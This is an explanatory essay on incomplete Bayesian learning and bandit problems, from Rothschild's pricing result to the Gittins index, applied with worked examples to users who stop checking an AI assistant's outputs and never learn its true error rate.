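# Can users who stop checking AI outputs learn of the errors? Incomplete Bayesian learning and the oversight of AI assistants

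## The question, and the argument to be tested

Economists and statisticians study incomplete learning in the theory of experimentation. It occurs when an agent chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value, draws the right conclusion from everything it observes, and still settles on one option without ever finding out which is best. This can happen when that option yields no evidence that would change the agent's mind. Economists first worked out the idea for sellers who do not know how customers will respond to a price. It applies just as well to people who use AI assistants, because someone who relies on outputs without checking them may see nothing that would reveal a mistake. To check (or verify) an output means to compare it with the truth or an independent source before relying on it, which takes some time or money.

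Suppose an analyst at an investment firm starts using an AI assistant that condenses company filings into one-page summaries. At first she checks the figures in each summary against the filing, which takes ten minutes. The first five summaries are correct, so she stops checking. If the assistant in fact gets one summary in four wrong, and the first five were correct by chance, would she ever learn that it is less accurate than she thinks?

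Many people say they would stop checking about as early as the analyst did. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for systematic literature reviews, found that 22 of 63 participants (34.9%) would accept its summaries and reports without checking them, although they had used it only briefly. The sample was small, the participants were only saying what they would do, and some of them may have been right to trust the system. Still, the result is enough to treat the analyst as an ordinary case.

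### How evidence moves a belief

The standard account of learning in this literature is Bayesian. It represents degrees of belief as probabilities. A person's prior is the probability she assigns to a hypothesis before taking some evidence into account, and her posterior is the probability she assigns afterwards. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the simplest case, in which the evidence rules out some possibilities. Their probability drops to zero, and the person scales up the rest by a common factor until the total is one again. More often, the evidence is possible under every hypothesis but more likely under some. By Bayes' rule, she then multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first to its probability under the second.

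Let the analyst consider two hypotheses. The assistant is either sound, with errors in 5% of summaries, or poor, with errors in 25%, and her prior is one half for each. Assume also that a check never misses an error. A clean check has probability 0.95 if the assistant is sound and 0.75 if it is poor, so after one clean check

P(poor) = (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.44.

Five clean checks in a row lower her probability of "poor" to 0.23. An error multiplies the odds of "poor" by five (0.25 divided by 0.05), which more than offsets six clean checks, so one at that point would raise her probability to 0.61.

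When both hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the ratio is one and the belief doesn't change. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) give an example in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. A seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct, and the curves cross at a price of 1, where both predict that half of the customers will buy. If she keeps charging that price, her belief will stay the same however many customers she observes. Harrison and colleagues call the price "uninformative". Unchecked use may have the same effect on the analyst. If a wrong summary looks the same as a right one until somebody opens the filing, a hundred unchecked summaries leave her belief at 0.23.

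### Earning now and learning for later

Her choice between checking and not checking is what statisticians call a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the standard story, a gambler faces several arms with unknown payouts and learns about an arm only by pulling it. Bergemann and Välimäki, in *Bandit Problems*, describe a trade-off between exploration, trying the arms to find the best, and exploitation, playing the arm that currently looks best. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, give the everyday example of choosing a restaurant. A diner who returns to a favourite can expect a good meal but learns nothing about the place that has just opened.

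Pure exploitation can fail for good after one piece of bad luck. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, recall the simplest case. Each of two arms pays either 0 or 1, and the gambler tries each once. The better arm happens to pay 0 and the worse one 1. A gambler who always pulls the arm with the higher average will then pull the worse arm forever. That first win keeps its average above zero, while the better arm's average stays at zero because the gambler never pulls it again. If the better arm pays out 70% of the time and the worse one 40%, the probability of this start is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. The phrase "with positive probability", which recurs throughout the literature, refers to a chance like this one, which is above zero but short of certain, and whose size still has to be calculated.

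A gambler who looked further ahead would try the neglected arm again. Theorists call an agent myopic if it considers only the present payoff, and patient if it also values information it can use later. They measure patience with a discount factor, the fraction of its full value that a payoff one round away is worth to the agent now. A payoff two rounds away is worth the square of that fraction, and so on. A myopic agent has a discount factor of zero.

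The difference appears when the analyst stops checking. Suppose each error she misses leads to 100 minutes of rework. A check takes ten minutes, so for a myopic user it is worthwhile only while she believes the error rate is above 10%. This checking threshold is the time a check takes divided by the time lost to an undetected error. Her believed error rate, averaged over the two hypotheses, starts at 15%. It falls to 10.6% after four clean checks and to 9.7% after the fifth, when she stops.

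A patient colleague with the same beliefs would also consider what a check could teach her about the next summary. On the myopic calculation, a sixth check loses about 0.3 minutes. But it has a 9.7% chance of turning up an error, which would raise her believed error rate to 17%, and checking the next summary would then gain about 7 minutes on average. That possibility is worth roughly 0.7 minutes, so she should make the sixth check if she gives the next summary even half the weight of the present one. This calculation still looks only one summary ahead, which in general falls short of the best plan, as Scully and Terenin (2025) show in *The Gittins Index*, a tutorial on the optimal policy for such problems. In their example, a person pays to open boxes and keeps the best prize found. Someone who always opens the box with the highest expected gain from the next step earns 11.3 on average,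 compared with 11.4 under the best plan. In other instances the gap can be arbitrarily large.

Patient users therefore stop checking later, but they may still stop too early. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that even a seller who experiments optimally may settle on the wrong price. Actual users probably fall between the myopic and patient extremes. Banihashem and colleagues, who list repeated use of an AI among their applications, suggest that people explore within short bursts of activity and are mostly myopic over longer spans. They model each burst as a new agent who makes a few decisions, plans them well, and knows everything that earlier agents observed. In their two-armed model, bursts of any fixed length leave some risk of permanent failure.

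### What "locked out" means

A user is locked out, or in a learning trap, when she can still check the assistant's outputs but never again thinks checking is worthwhile, although it is. Her mistaken belief keeps her from checking, and only a check would correct it. The analyst in her second month still has the filings on her screen and knows how to read them, but she has concluded, on decent evidence, that a check isn't worth ten minutes.

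Being locked out is different from losing the skill to check. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define overreliance as the behaviour of adopting a wrong output or delegating a task one should have kept. They distinguish it from overdependence, a longer pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgment, and argue that both can lead to deskilling. A deskilled user may want to check but no longer be able to. A locked-out user still has the skill, so training her to read filings would not make her start checking again. In practice, being locked out can lead to deskilling, since unused skills fade and each check then takes longer.

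A user may also lack access, for instance because a supplier withholds the documents behind its summaries. She knows that she cannot tell whether the summaries are right, and she can protest or switch suppliers. The analyst has nothing to complain about, because nothing blocks her access.

Her state also differs somewhat from the "throughput lock-in" that Hila (2026) describes in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*. Hila describes trusting users who want quantity more than quality. They accept outputs by default, discover hidden errors late, and then do little about them. They stay in this state largely because of their own priorities. The analyst minds every error, since each one loses her 100 minutes, and she would resume checking as soon as she believed the error rate was above 10%.

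### The premises

The argument that a user like her can end up locked out rests on five premises.

1. The user checks only while checking seems worth its cost.
2. Unchecked use brings no evidence of errors.
3. The user reads the evidence she has correctly.
4. The AI's error rate stays the same over time, and is the same across tasks.
5. Nobody else supplies evidence.

Conclusion: with positive probability, a user whose AI ought to be checked stops checking and never finds out.

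If the analyst's assistant is poor, there is still about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) that her first five checks all come out clean. Her believed error rate then drops below the threshold, and she stops checking (premise 1). After that, she gets no evidence from her own work (premise 2) or from colleagues (premise 5). Because she reads the evidence correctly, she treats the absence of news as uninformative and doesn't change her belief (premise 3). The assistant never changes in a way that might make her check again (premise 4). She keeps losing an average of 15 minutes per summary, which is the 25 minutes of expected rework minus the 10 minutes a check would have taken.

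Each premise is a simplification, and other models of AI use differ on the same points. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of how people deal with AI-generated content, comes close to premise 1. Its simulated user accepts, checks or discards an item according to her trust so far, the stakes, and the effort she has left. Without the limit on effort, she checked 70.2% of items, more than twice her usual rate, but her losses relative to the best choices fell by only four percentage points. In ordinary use, the effort of checking goes into comparing a claim with a trusted source, putting the question to several models, or asking a local expert (*Alignment Debt*, 2025).

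*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) presents the existing model closest to the whole argument. Its users repeatedly solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify it, and they learn the truth about the AI only when they verify. Unchecked use gives them a weaker signal that is biased towards optimism, whereas under premise 2 it gives them no signal at all. Whether premise 2 is too pessimistic depends on how often unchecked errors surface later by themselves. Premise 3 could also be wrong, because a real user might count every week without a visible error as a success. Users in the model can also watch one another. When seeing colleagues accept answers unchecked made the practice more attractive, the model's measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to about 0.51. Watching colleagues therefore does not provide the outside evidence that premise 5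 excludes unless somebody is checking.

Premise 4 is the least realistic of the five. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) starts from the observation that an AI can answer one question perfectly and fail on another that looks almost the same, while users see only coarse signals of overall quality. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with safe spans of 2 metres and weak spans of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long ones, so the average span she experiences is 6.8 metres. An analyst using such an assistant would have to learn how its error rate varies across questions, whereas under premise 4 she has only a single rate to learn. In that respect the premise makes her task easier than it really is. It also rules out the possibility that a new task or a new version of the assistant prompts her to check again.

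Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion is only about what can happen. The probability is positive but may be tiny, and its size has to be worked out case by case. For the analyst with a poor assistant, 24% is a minimum, since she might also find an error, carry on, and stop after a later run of clean checks. The figure doesn't show that she reasoned badly. If half of all assistants are poor, then about 23 in 100 analysts who stop after five clean checks have a poor one, which matches their posterior.

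How long an analyst keeps checking her assistant depends heavily on her prior, which Bayes' rule does not supply. *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians want one that is also free from bias. An analyst who initially thought her assistant was 80% likely to be poor would stop checking only after eleven clean checks in a row, which a poor assistant would produce about 4% of the time. If she started at 20% instead, she would put the error rate at 9%, which is below her threshold for checking, so she would never check.

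## Rothschild's result: a rational experimenter can settle on the worse option

Rothschild's 1974 article is about a shop that, unlike the textbook monopolist, doesn't know its demand curve and so can't read the best price off it. The shop can find out whether customers will pay a given price only by charging it. Like the analyst with her summaries, it learns from actions that it also has other reasons to take.

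### The shop and its prices

Customers arrive one at a time. The shop quotes each of them a price from a short fixed list, and the customer either buys or leaves. At every price on the list some fixed share of customers would buy, but the shop doesn't know these shares. It starts with a prior over them and updates by Bayes' rule after each customer. It chooses prices to maximise the expected value of

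profit from this customer + δ × profit from the next + δ² × profit from the one after + …

where δ is the discount factor. With two prices on the list this is a two-armed bandit, in which the prices are the arms and a sale is a win. In the simplest version the two arms are independent, so that sales at one price carry no information about demand at the other.

Rothschild proved that a shop following the best possible policy will, with positive probability, end up charging the less profitable price forever. Two shops with identical customers and identical priors can therefore settle on different prices, even though neither has made an error of reasoning. The result interested economists because it offered an explanation of why prices for the same good continue to differ.

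### How the better price drops out

Let A be the more profitable price and B the less profitable one. Some customers refuse even A, so a run of refusals of any length has a probability above zero. Each refusal lowers the shop's estimate of A, and a long enough run makes B look better. A more patient shop will keep trying A for longer, but as long as δ is below one, it will switch to B if the refusals continue. Because the shop discounts future profits, its total gain from discovering that A is good is finite. Each refusal makes that discovery less likely, while each further trial of A still means giving up some profit at B.

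After switching to B, the shop still collects data from every customer, but all of it is about B, so its belief about A stops changing. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, describe an arm that nobody plays as "frozen".

The shop will now return to A only if B disappoints. As more customers come, its estimate of B approaches B's true worth. If that worth is above the level at which the shop gave up on A, there is a positive probability that the estimate never falls below that level. The probability of permanent error is therefore at least the chance of the bad run at A multiplied by the chance that B never disappoints, which is above zero.

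The argument is simpler when the shop knows B's worth from the start, because B's results then can't lower the shop's estimate of it. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, studied this kind of choice between a known arm and an unknown one. They showed that, for a wide class of discounting schemes, an agent who takes the known arm once should take it every time after that. The class includes the constant discount factor used here and a fixed number of rounds that all count equally.

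The shop can't keep switching between the two prices for ever unless they are equally profitable. If it charged both infinitely often, it would learn both shares exactly, and from then on it would have no reason to charge the worse one. So the shop is certain to settle on a single price, though this argument doesn't show which one.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a shop knows from long experience that its usual price earns £4.50 per visitor on average. At a new price each sale would earn £10, so the new price is better if more than 45% of visitors buy. In fact 60% would, so the new price would earn £6 per visitor on average. The shop starts with no information about this share and considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). After s sales to n visitors at the new price, its estimate of the share is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

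The estimate starts at one half, so a myopic shop expects £5 from the new price and tries it. The first visitor refuses with probability 40%. If that happens, the estimate drops to one third and the expected profit to £3.33. The shop then returns to its usual price and never leaves it. It may also give up later, after an early sale followed by several refusals. In total, the myopic shop has about a 60% chance of abandoning the better price.

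A patient shop with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps the new price after one refusal but gives it up after two in a row, which happens with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The explanation uses a solution to the underlying problem that John Gittins and David Jones published in 1974, the year of the pricing article. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, repeats the statistician Peter Whittle's story that the problem had sapped the energies of Allied analysts during the Second World War.

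Their solution gives every option a number, now called the Gittins index, that depends only on the agent's beliefs about that option and on the discount factor. Imagine that the agent tries the option for a while and may drop it whenever the results are poor. For each rule about when to drop it, compute

(expected discounted payoff until dropping it) / (expected discounted number of rounds until dropping it).

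The index is the highest value of this ratio that any rule can achieve. It is also the sure payment per round that would leave the agent indifferent between taking the payment from now on and trying the option at least once more. If an option's payoff is known, its index equals that payoff. Gittins and Jones proved that the agent does best by always choosing the option with the highest index. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, consider this perhaps the most powerful result about bandit problems. It replaces one enormous calculation over all combinations of beliefs with a small calculation for each option. The result requires independent options, a constant discount factor, an unlimited number of rounds, and beliefs about each option that don't change while it is unused. Scully and Terenin point out that choosing the highest index is often not exactly optimal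 when these conditions don't hold.

In units of £10, the usual price has an index of 0.45. A crude rule for the new price after one refusal is to quote it to one more visitor, keep it for ever if she buys, and drop it if she doesn't. The shop puts her chance of buying at 1/3, and raises its estimate to 1/2 if she buys. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the visitors after her count as much as nine visitors today. The expected discounted number of sales is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 × 9 × 1/2, or 1.83, and the expected discounted number of visitors quoted the new price is 1 + 1/3 × 9, or 4. The ratio is 0.458, which is already above 0.45, and better rules give a higher ratio. After two refusals, the same crude rule gives only 0.354.

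Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, tabulated exact values of the index for doctors choosing between treatments with unknown success rates. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a uniform prior, the index is 0.70 before any trial, 0.50 after one failure and 0.38 after two (printed multiplied by ten, as 7.028, 5.001 and 3.796). The patient shop should therefore stay after one refusal, since 0.50 exceeds 0.45, and leave after two. Katehakis and Derman also cover less patient agents. In the following table, the row for a discount factor of zero contains the plain estimates a myopic shop would use.

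| Discount factor | Index before any trial | After one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

A moderately patient shop, with a discount factor of 0.75, gives up after a single refusal, just as the myopic one does.

The shop with a factor of 0.9 faces more than this 16% risk, because it can also quit later. After one sale and three refusals the index is 0.434, which is again below 0.45. The shop can reach that point without having quit earlier if the sale comes first or second, and these two sequences add 7.7 percentage points. Including all later quitting points brings the total to a little over 30%, so patience roughly halves the risk.

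The patient shop quits after two refusals even though its posterior probability that the new price is better is 0.55³, or about 17%. At a discount factor of 0.9, the entire future counts as much as ten visitors, so a permanent loss of £1.50 per visitor has a present value of only £15, which the shop must weigh against the cost of more trials.

The same indices suggest that settling permanently on a much worse option takes more bad luck than settling on a slightly worse one. Suppose a gambler faces two untested machines that pay out 60% and 45% of the time, with a uniform prior for each and a discount factor of 0.9. Two losses in a row on the better machine leave its index at 0.38, where it stays unless the gambler plays that machine again. The other machine's index will eventually approach 0.45, so it may well never fall below 0.38. If that machine paid out only 30% of the time, its index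 would sooner or later fall below 0.38 and the gambler would return to the better one. The gambler would stay with such a poor machine only if the better one's index fell below 0.30. The quickest way for that to happen is to lose the first four plays, which has a probability of 2.6%; after three losses the index is still 0.302. A longer bad run that includes a win can also take the index that low. After one win and nine losses, for example, it is 0.21.

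### Beyond a short list of prices

Andrew McLennan (1984) showed that a seller may stop learning even when it can charge any price, rather than choosing from a fixed list, and so could experiment with small, inexpensive changes. In his model, as Harrison and colleagues recount, the seller can choose from a continuum of prices and knows that one of two straight-line demand curves is correct. For some pairs of curves, even a patient seller's price may converge to the uninformative price, where the curves cross. The seller then stops learning because sales at that price are the same under both curves.

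Small price variations don't solve the seller's problem. Near the best price, the profit lost to a deviation shrinks with the square of its size, but so does the information in a customer's response when the price is close to the crossing point. A deviation one tenth as large loses about a hundredth as much profit and yields about a hundredth as much information, so a smaller experiment doesn't give the seller more information per dollar lost.

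Harrison and colleagues analysed the myopic version of this seller because firms that set prices statistically commonly estimate demand, charge the best price for that estimate, and repeat. In the example whose curves cross at a price of 1, the share of customers who buy at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 0.78 under the steep curve and 1.33 under the flat one. A seller who gives the flat curve a probability of two thirds expects a share of 1 − 0.5p, for which the best price is exactly 1. Both curves predict the same share at that price, so she learns nothing from her sales and keeps charging it. Harrison and colleagues call this probability of two thirds the "confounding belief".

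A seller can get stuck without starting at exactly that belief. They proved that with straight-line curves, the myopic seller's belief can approach two thirds but never jump over it. So if she starts at one half, her belief ends up either at two thirds, where she is stuck, or at zero, where she is certain of the steep curve. A Bayesian's present belief equals the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities. This means 1/2 must equal 2/3 times the probability of getting stuck, so that probability is 3/4. She is certain to get stuck if the flat curve is the true one, and has a one-half chance of getting stuck if the steep one is. In simulations, the seller's average loss after 500 customers equaled the ideal profit from 27.4 customers, and it kept growing in proportion to the number of customers.

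Yet a myopic seller can avoid getting stuck in a slightly different market. Harrison and colleagues found that, with a pair of S-shaped demand curves, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief passes 0.54. The uninformative price, 0.95, lies inside the gap, so she never charges it. Her belief approaches the truth exponentially fast, and her total loss levels off at about the ideal profit from four customers. A myopic experimenter can get stuck only if some belief she might reach would lead her to choose an action that teaches her nothing.

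Richard Kihlstrom, Leonard Mirman and Andrew Postlewaite (1984) applied Rothschild's result to consumers, who learn how well a product suits them by consuming it, and wrote of a "Rothschild effect". A customer with two bad experiences of a good product may rationally never buy it again. David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer (1988) allowed for far more general sets of actions and described the conditions under which learning can stop. The agent's action must be the best one for its immediate payoff, given what the agent believes, and its results must leave that belief unchanged. The agent's patience no longer matters at that point, because the agent expects to learn nothing more that could improve its later choices.

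Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton, Christopher Harris and Bruno Jullien (1991) asked when learning is adequate, meaning that the agent ends up with the same payoff as with full knowledge. Adequate learning can still leave a great deal unknown, since a diner who has found the best restaurant in town loses nothing by never discovering how bad the worst one is. Aghion and his coauthors found that whether learning is adequate depends on local properties of the payoffs, such as smoothness. If profit rises smoothly to a single peak and chance plays no part in sales, a seller can raise the price slightly, see which way profit moves, and keep adjusting the price until profit reaches its peak. If there are several peaks, a seller who makes small experiments around a low one learns nothing about a higher one elsewhere.

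The number of options doesn't matter much. *Denumerable-Armed Bandits* (Banks and Sundaram, 1992) considers finitely or infinitely many independent arms, each belonging to one of a finite number of types. Any arm that an optimal strategy selects, at any time, has a positive probability of remaining an optimal choice forever. This applies to job seekers choosing among employers as much as to shops. An arm is more likely to remain optimal if its true type is better, provided that good results are always stronger evidence for better types. Without that condition, an arm of a worse type may be more likely to remain optimal. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extends the result to a more general class of bandit problems with discounting. The "endogenous data" in its title are evidence that exists only because of the agent's own choices.

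In all of these models, customers don't care what the seller learns from them, and demand never changes. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* shows what can happen when buyers know that a purchase today may lead to a higher price tomorrow. They have a reason to refuse, and the seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing useful. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, drop the assumption that conditions stay constant. Their principal uses records of past infractions to decide when and how intensely to monitor, but can't see the underlying conditions change. If the principal considers only the present payoff, the historical data have no value.

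### Beliefs that settle without reaching the truth

Probability theory guarantees that a Bayesian's beliefs will settle, but not that they will be correct. Harrison and colleagues show that the seller's beliefs converge under every pricing policy, which means only that they eventually stop moving by any noticeable amount. This holds even for a seller who charges the uninformative price from the first day and never learns anything, so stable beliefs are not evidence of correct ones.

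Beliefs converge to the truth only if the agent keeps making informative choices. If the two demand curves differ by at least some fixed amount at every price the seller charges, her belief approaches the truth exponentially fast. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) contains a similar condition for an agent who divides time between a safe and a risky option. Under suitable assumptions, the agent learns the truth about the risky option in the long run if and only if the total time spent on it is infinite. An agent who stops after a fixed trial period, however long, will therefore always have some doubt about the risky option.

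The stuck agent may also judge fairly accurately how little she knows, as the analyst did when she stopped checking. The myopic seller who starts at one half and gets stuck is right to give the flat curve a probability of two thirds. That is a sensible average, but she never learns which curve her own market has. But the gambler who gives up on a good machine after two losses is too pessimistic about it, and nothing later corrects him.

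### Discounting and the size of the risk

All the results about patient agents depend on discounting. As Jacko notes, Kelly (1981) proved that learning is complete when the agent doesn't discount, meaning that in the long run she identifies the better arm with probability one. In Kelly's setting, where arms have win-or-lose payoffs and a common prior, the optimal policy approaches a simple rule as the discount factor approaches one. The agent plays the arm with the fewest losses so far and breaks ties in favour of the arm with the most wins. An agent following this rule can't abandon an arm for good, because every loss on the other arm brings the first one closer to another turn.

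Such certainty can also reduce an agent's winnings. If one machine wins 60% of the time and the other 45%, the rule of keeping their losses equal means playing the better machine on only about 58% of rounds, for ever. An agent who follows it can learn everything and still earn less than one who stopped experimenting early and stayed with the better machine.

Researchers disagree about which goal makes sense. Jacko distinguishes a school descending from Herbert Robbins, which puts identifying the better arm first, from two others that weigh learning against immediate payoff. Robbins measured success by the long-run average payoff. Any finite amount of experimenting leaves that average unchanged, and so do endless experiments that become rare enough, so policies that force continued learning look attractive by this measure. The long-run average can mislead over shorter spans. Berry, Chen and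 colleagues (1997), in *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms*, discuss a strategy for an unlimited supply of machines with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It keeps the first machine until it has failed once, the second until it has failed twice in a row, and so on. Its success rate eventually approaches 100%, but is only 79% over the first 500 rounds because the strategy spends too much time on mediocre machines. Berry and colleagues present strategies that reach 92% over the same span.

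The probability of permanent error therefore depends on how heavily the agent discounts future profits, and the example's factor of 0.9 exaggerates the risk. A shop with a thousand visitors a year that discounts profits by 5% a year has a discount factor of about 0.99995 per visitor. By a rough calculation, it would accept at least eight refusals in a row at the start before giving up on the new price. If 60% of visitors would buy, the probability of such a run is below one in a thousand. The theorem still holds for this shop, since the probability is positive, but the owner could reasonably ignore a risk this small.

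A short future has much the same effect as heavy discounting. Suppose the owner values all visitors equally but will close the shop after a fixed number of them. Once the first visitor has refused the new price, trying it again is worthwhile only if at least six visitors are still to come. With five or fewer, she should return to the usual price, even though she believes there is a 30% chance that the new one is better.

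## Checking AI outputs as an experiment: when a careful user stops too early

A person who checks an AI's outputs runs an experiment much like the shop's. Each check takes time, may prevent a loss, and gives some evidence about how good the AI is. Rothschild's theory needs only a few changes to fit the decision of whether to keep checking, but those changes make the user more likely to stop too early and less likely to correct the mistake.

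### The checking threshold

Suppose that each output is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others, and that the user doesn't know this probability. Checking an output lowers her payoff by c and always reveals whether the output is wrong. An error she misses lowers her payoff by L. If she uses an output without checking it, she doesn't learn whether it was wrong.

If she checks the next output, she pays c. If she doesn't, she expects to lose m × L, where m is her believed error rate. A myopic user therefore checks when

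m × L > c, or m > c/L.

This ratio is the checking threshold, which was 10% in the analyst's case.

A user who finds an error still has to correct it, so L should include only what she gains by finding it now. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) make this explicit in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, which models workers who choose whether to delegate a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. Finding an error is worth the worker's stake in success, times the chance that her own attempt succeeds, minus the cost of redoing the task. When a check finds every error, their threshold for checking reduces to c/L.

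*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives a similar rule for software agents that must decide whether to rely on a stored memory. These agents can also abstain, and a check wastes money if no result would change what the agent does. A user can abstain by doing the task by hand, which becomes attractive when she thinks the AI is very poor.

The most doubtful assumption is that unchecked use reveals nothing. It means that the user bears the loss L without ever tracing it to the AI, but some errors become apparent without a check. *PA-User* treats an item that its simulated user accepts unchecked as weak evidence, with a weight between zero and one, because she notices only obvious failures. The model here sets that weight to zero, which is close to the truth in some settings. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026),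 participants who never learned the right answers didn't significantly adjust their reliance to how good the assistant was.

Computer scientists have studied almost the same problem since 1992 under the name "apple tasting". Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, describe a worker in a packaging plant who must pick out rotten apples. She can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, and she can't sell an apple she has tasted. In their practical example, credit card fraud, a company learns at once whether a payment is fraudulent only if it investigates, and investigating costs money even when the payment is genuine. Unlike the user in the simple model, the apple taster can use an apple's appearance to help her decide whether to taste it.

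### An action that teaches nothing

Rothschild's shop is mistaken about the price it no longer charges, but it still learns about the price it has kept. The AI user settles on not checking, so she learns nothing more about the AI's errors and remains mistaken about an AI she may use fifty times a day.

This removes one of the shop's protections, since the shop may return to the better price if it earns less than expected from the worse one. A run of clean checks is enough to make the user stop checking for good when she shouldn't, because she then sees no results that could change her mind. The shop also knows fairly accurately what it earns from the price it has chosen, while a user who has stopped checking may misjudge how well her choice is working, because she doesn't see how much harm the AI's errors are doing.

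Checking is the unknown arm of a bandit problem, and unchecked use is the known arm, with a return of zero. Compared with unchecked use, a check gains L − c if it finds an error and loses c if it doesn't. Berry and Fristedt studied this kind of problem, and their work implies that with a constant discount factor, a user who stops checking should never start again.

A model in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) illustrates the role of the missing feedback, because its human overseer is as myopic as the AI user but sees what happens. She is a warehouse operator supervising a robot that wants to fetch an item at high speed. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the proposal is hazardous and would step in only above 34%, so she lets the robot go ahead. If the proposal is hazardous, the stack topples with probability 70% and the item falls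 with probability 20%. Neither can happen if the proposal is safe, so either would reveal the hazard. In the remaining 10% of cases, the pick looks normal but the shelf is unstable afterwards. That outcome is twice as likely under a hazardous proposal as under a safe one, so it raises her probability of a hazard to 46%. Every possible outcome of a hazardous retrieval therefore takes her above the 34% threshold, and a single one is enough to end her misplaced trust.

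### Three clean checks

Suppose the analyst's firm gives her a new assistant that links each figure to its page in the filing, so a check takes five minutes instead of ten. She still loses 100 minutes to each missed error, so her threshold is 5%. She thinks the assistant is equally likely to be good, with errors in 1% of summaries, or bad, with errors in 10%.

A clean check has probability 0.99 if the assistant is good and 0.90 if it is bad, so each clean check multiplies the odds that the assistant is bad by 10/11. Each error multiplies those odds by 10. The analyst's beliefs change as follows if her first checks are all clean.

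| Clean checks so far | Probability of "bad" | Believed error rate | Expected gain from checking the next summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.50% | +0.50 minutes |
| 1 | 47.6% | 5.29% | +0.29 minutes |
| 2 | 45.2% | 5.07% | +0.07 minutes |
| 3 | 42.9% | 4.86% | −0.14 minutes |

If she is myopic, she stops after the third. Her beliefs have hardly changed, but she has gone from checking every summary to checking none.

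A bad assistant produces three clean summaries in a row with probability 0.9³, or 73%. If she finds an error among the first three, she keeps checking for a long time, because it takes about 24 clean checks to cancel out one error. She may still stop later after a long enough clean run, which brings the total probability that she stops for good with a bad assistant to 75%. After she stops, she loses an average of ten minutes per summary to errors, while checking would take her five.

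If the assistant is good, she is certain to stop checking eventually, and she is right to. Missed errors then take up one minute of her time per summary on average, so she saves four minutes by not checking. She can't tell this case from the one in which she stops too early, because in both she has seen the same clean checks, holds the same belief, and no longer observes how good the assistant is. Harrison and colleagues make a corresponding exception for their seller, whose loss need not keep growing if the uninformative price is the best one.

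Of 100 analysts who stop after three clean checks, about 57 have a good assistant and 43 a bad one. On each round of summaries, the 57 together save 228 minutes by not checking, and the 43 lose 215. Stopping is therefore only slightly better than checking, on average, for the next summary. A myopic user accepts a large risk of permanent loss for that small gain.

### How large the risk can be

There is a simple upper limit on the probability that a bad AI escapes detection. Take any sequence of results that ends with the user giving up checking. By Bayes' rule,

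odds of "bad" at the end = prior odds × P(sequence if bad) / P(sequence if good),

which can be rearranged as

P(sequence if bad) = P(sequence if good) × (odds at the end / prior odds).

Now suppose that she never stops until the odds have fallen to some limit, and add up all the sequences on which she stops. The probabilities for a good AI can't add up to more than one. So

P(she stops if the AI is bad) ≤ limit / prior odds.

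The analyst's believed error rate equals 5% when the odds of "bad" are 0.8, and her prior odds are 1. The bound is the ratio of these odds, 80%, which is close to the actual 75%. The two differ because her odds fall slightly below 0.8 instead of landing exactly on it. For the seller with two straight-line demand curves, whose odds can't jump past the limit, Harrison and colleagues find that the same ratio gives the exact probability.

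A cautious user can use the bound to choose how long to check. If the analyst continues until her probability of "bad" falls to 5%, the odds are 1 to 19 and her risk is at most 5.3%; the actual risk is 5.1%. This takes 31 clean checks in a row, or more if she finds an error on the way.

If the assistant is good, she loses about two and a half hours on average by being this cautious, because she makes about 42 checks instead of four and each extra check takes four minutes more than it saves. If the assistant is bad, the longer trial saves her about eleven and a half hours over the first 200 summaries, and the saving keeps growing after that.

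How long a patient user should check depends on her discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, the future counts as much as 100 summaries, and her best plan is to stop after 25 clean checks in a row. By then she believes the error rate is about 1.8%, far below the myopic threshold of 5%. If the assistant is bad, her risk of stopping too early is about 9%.

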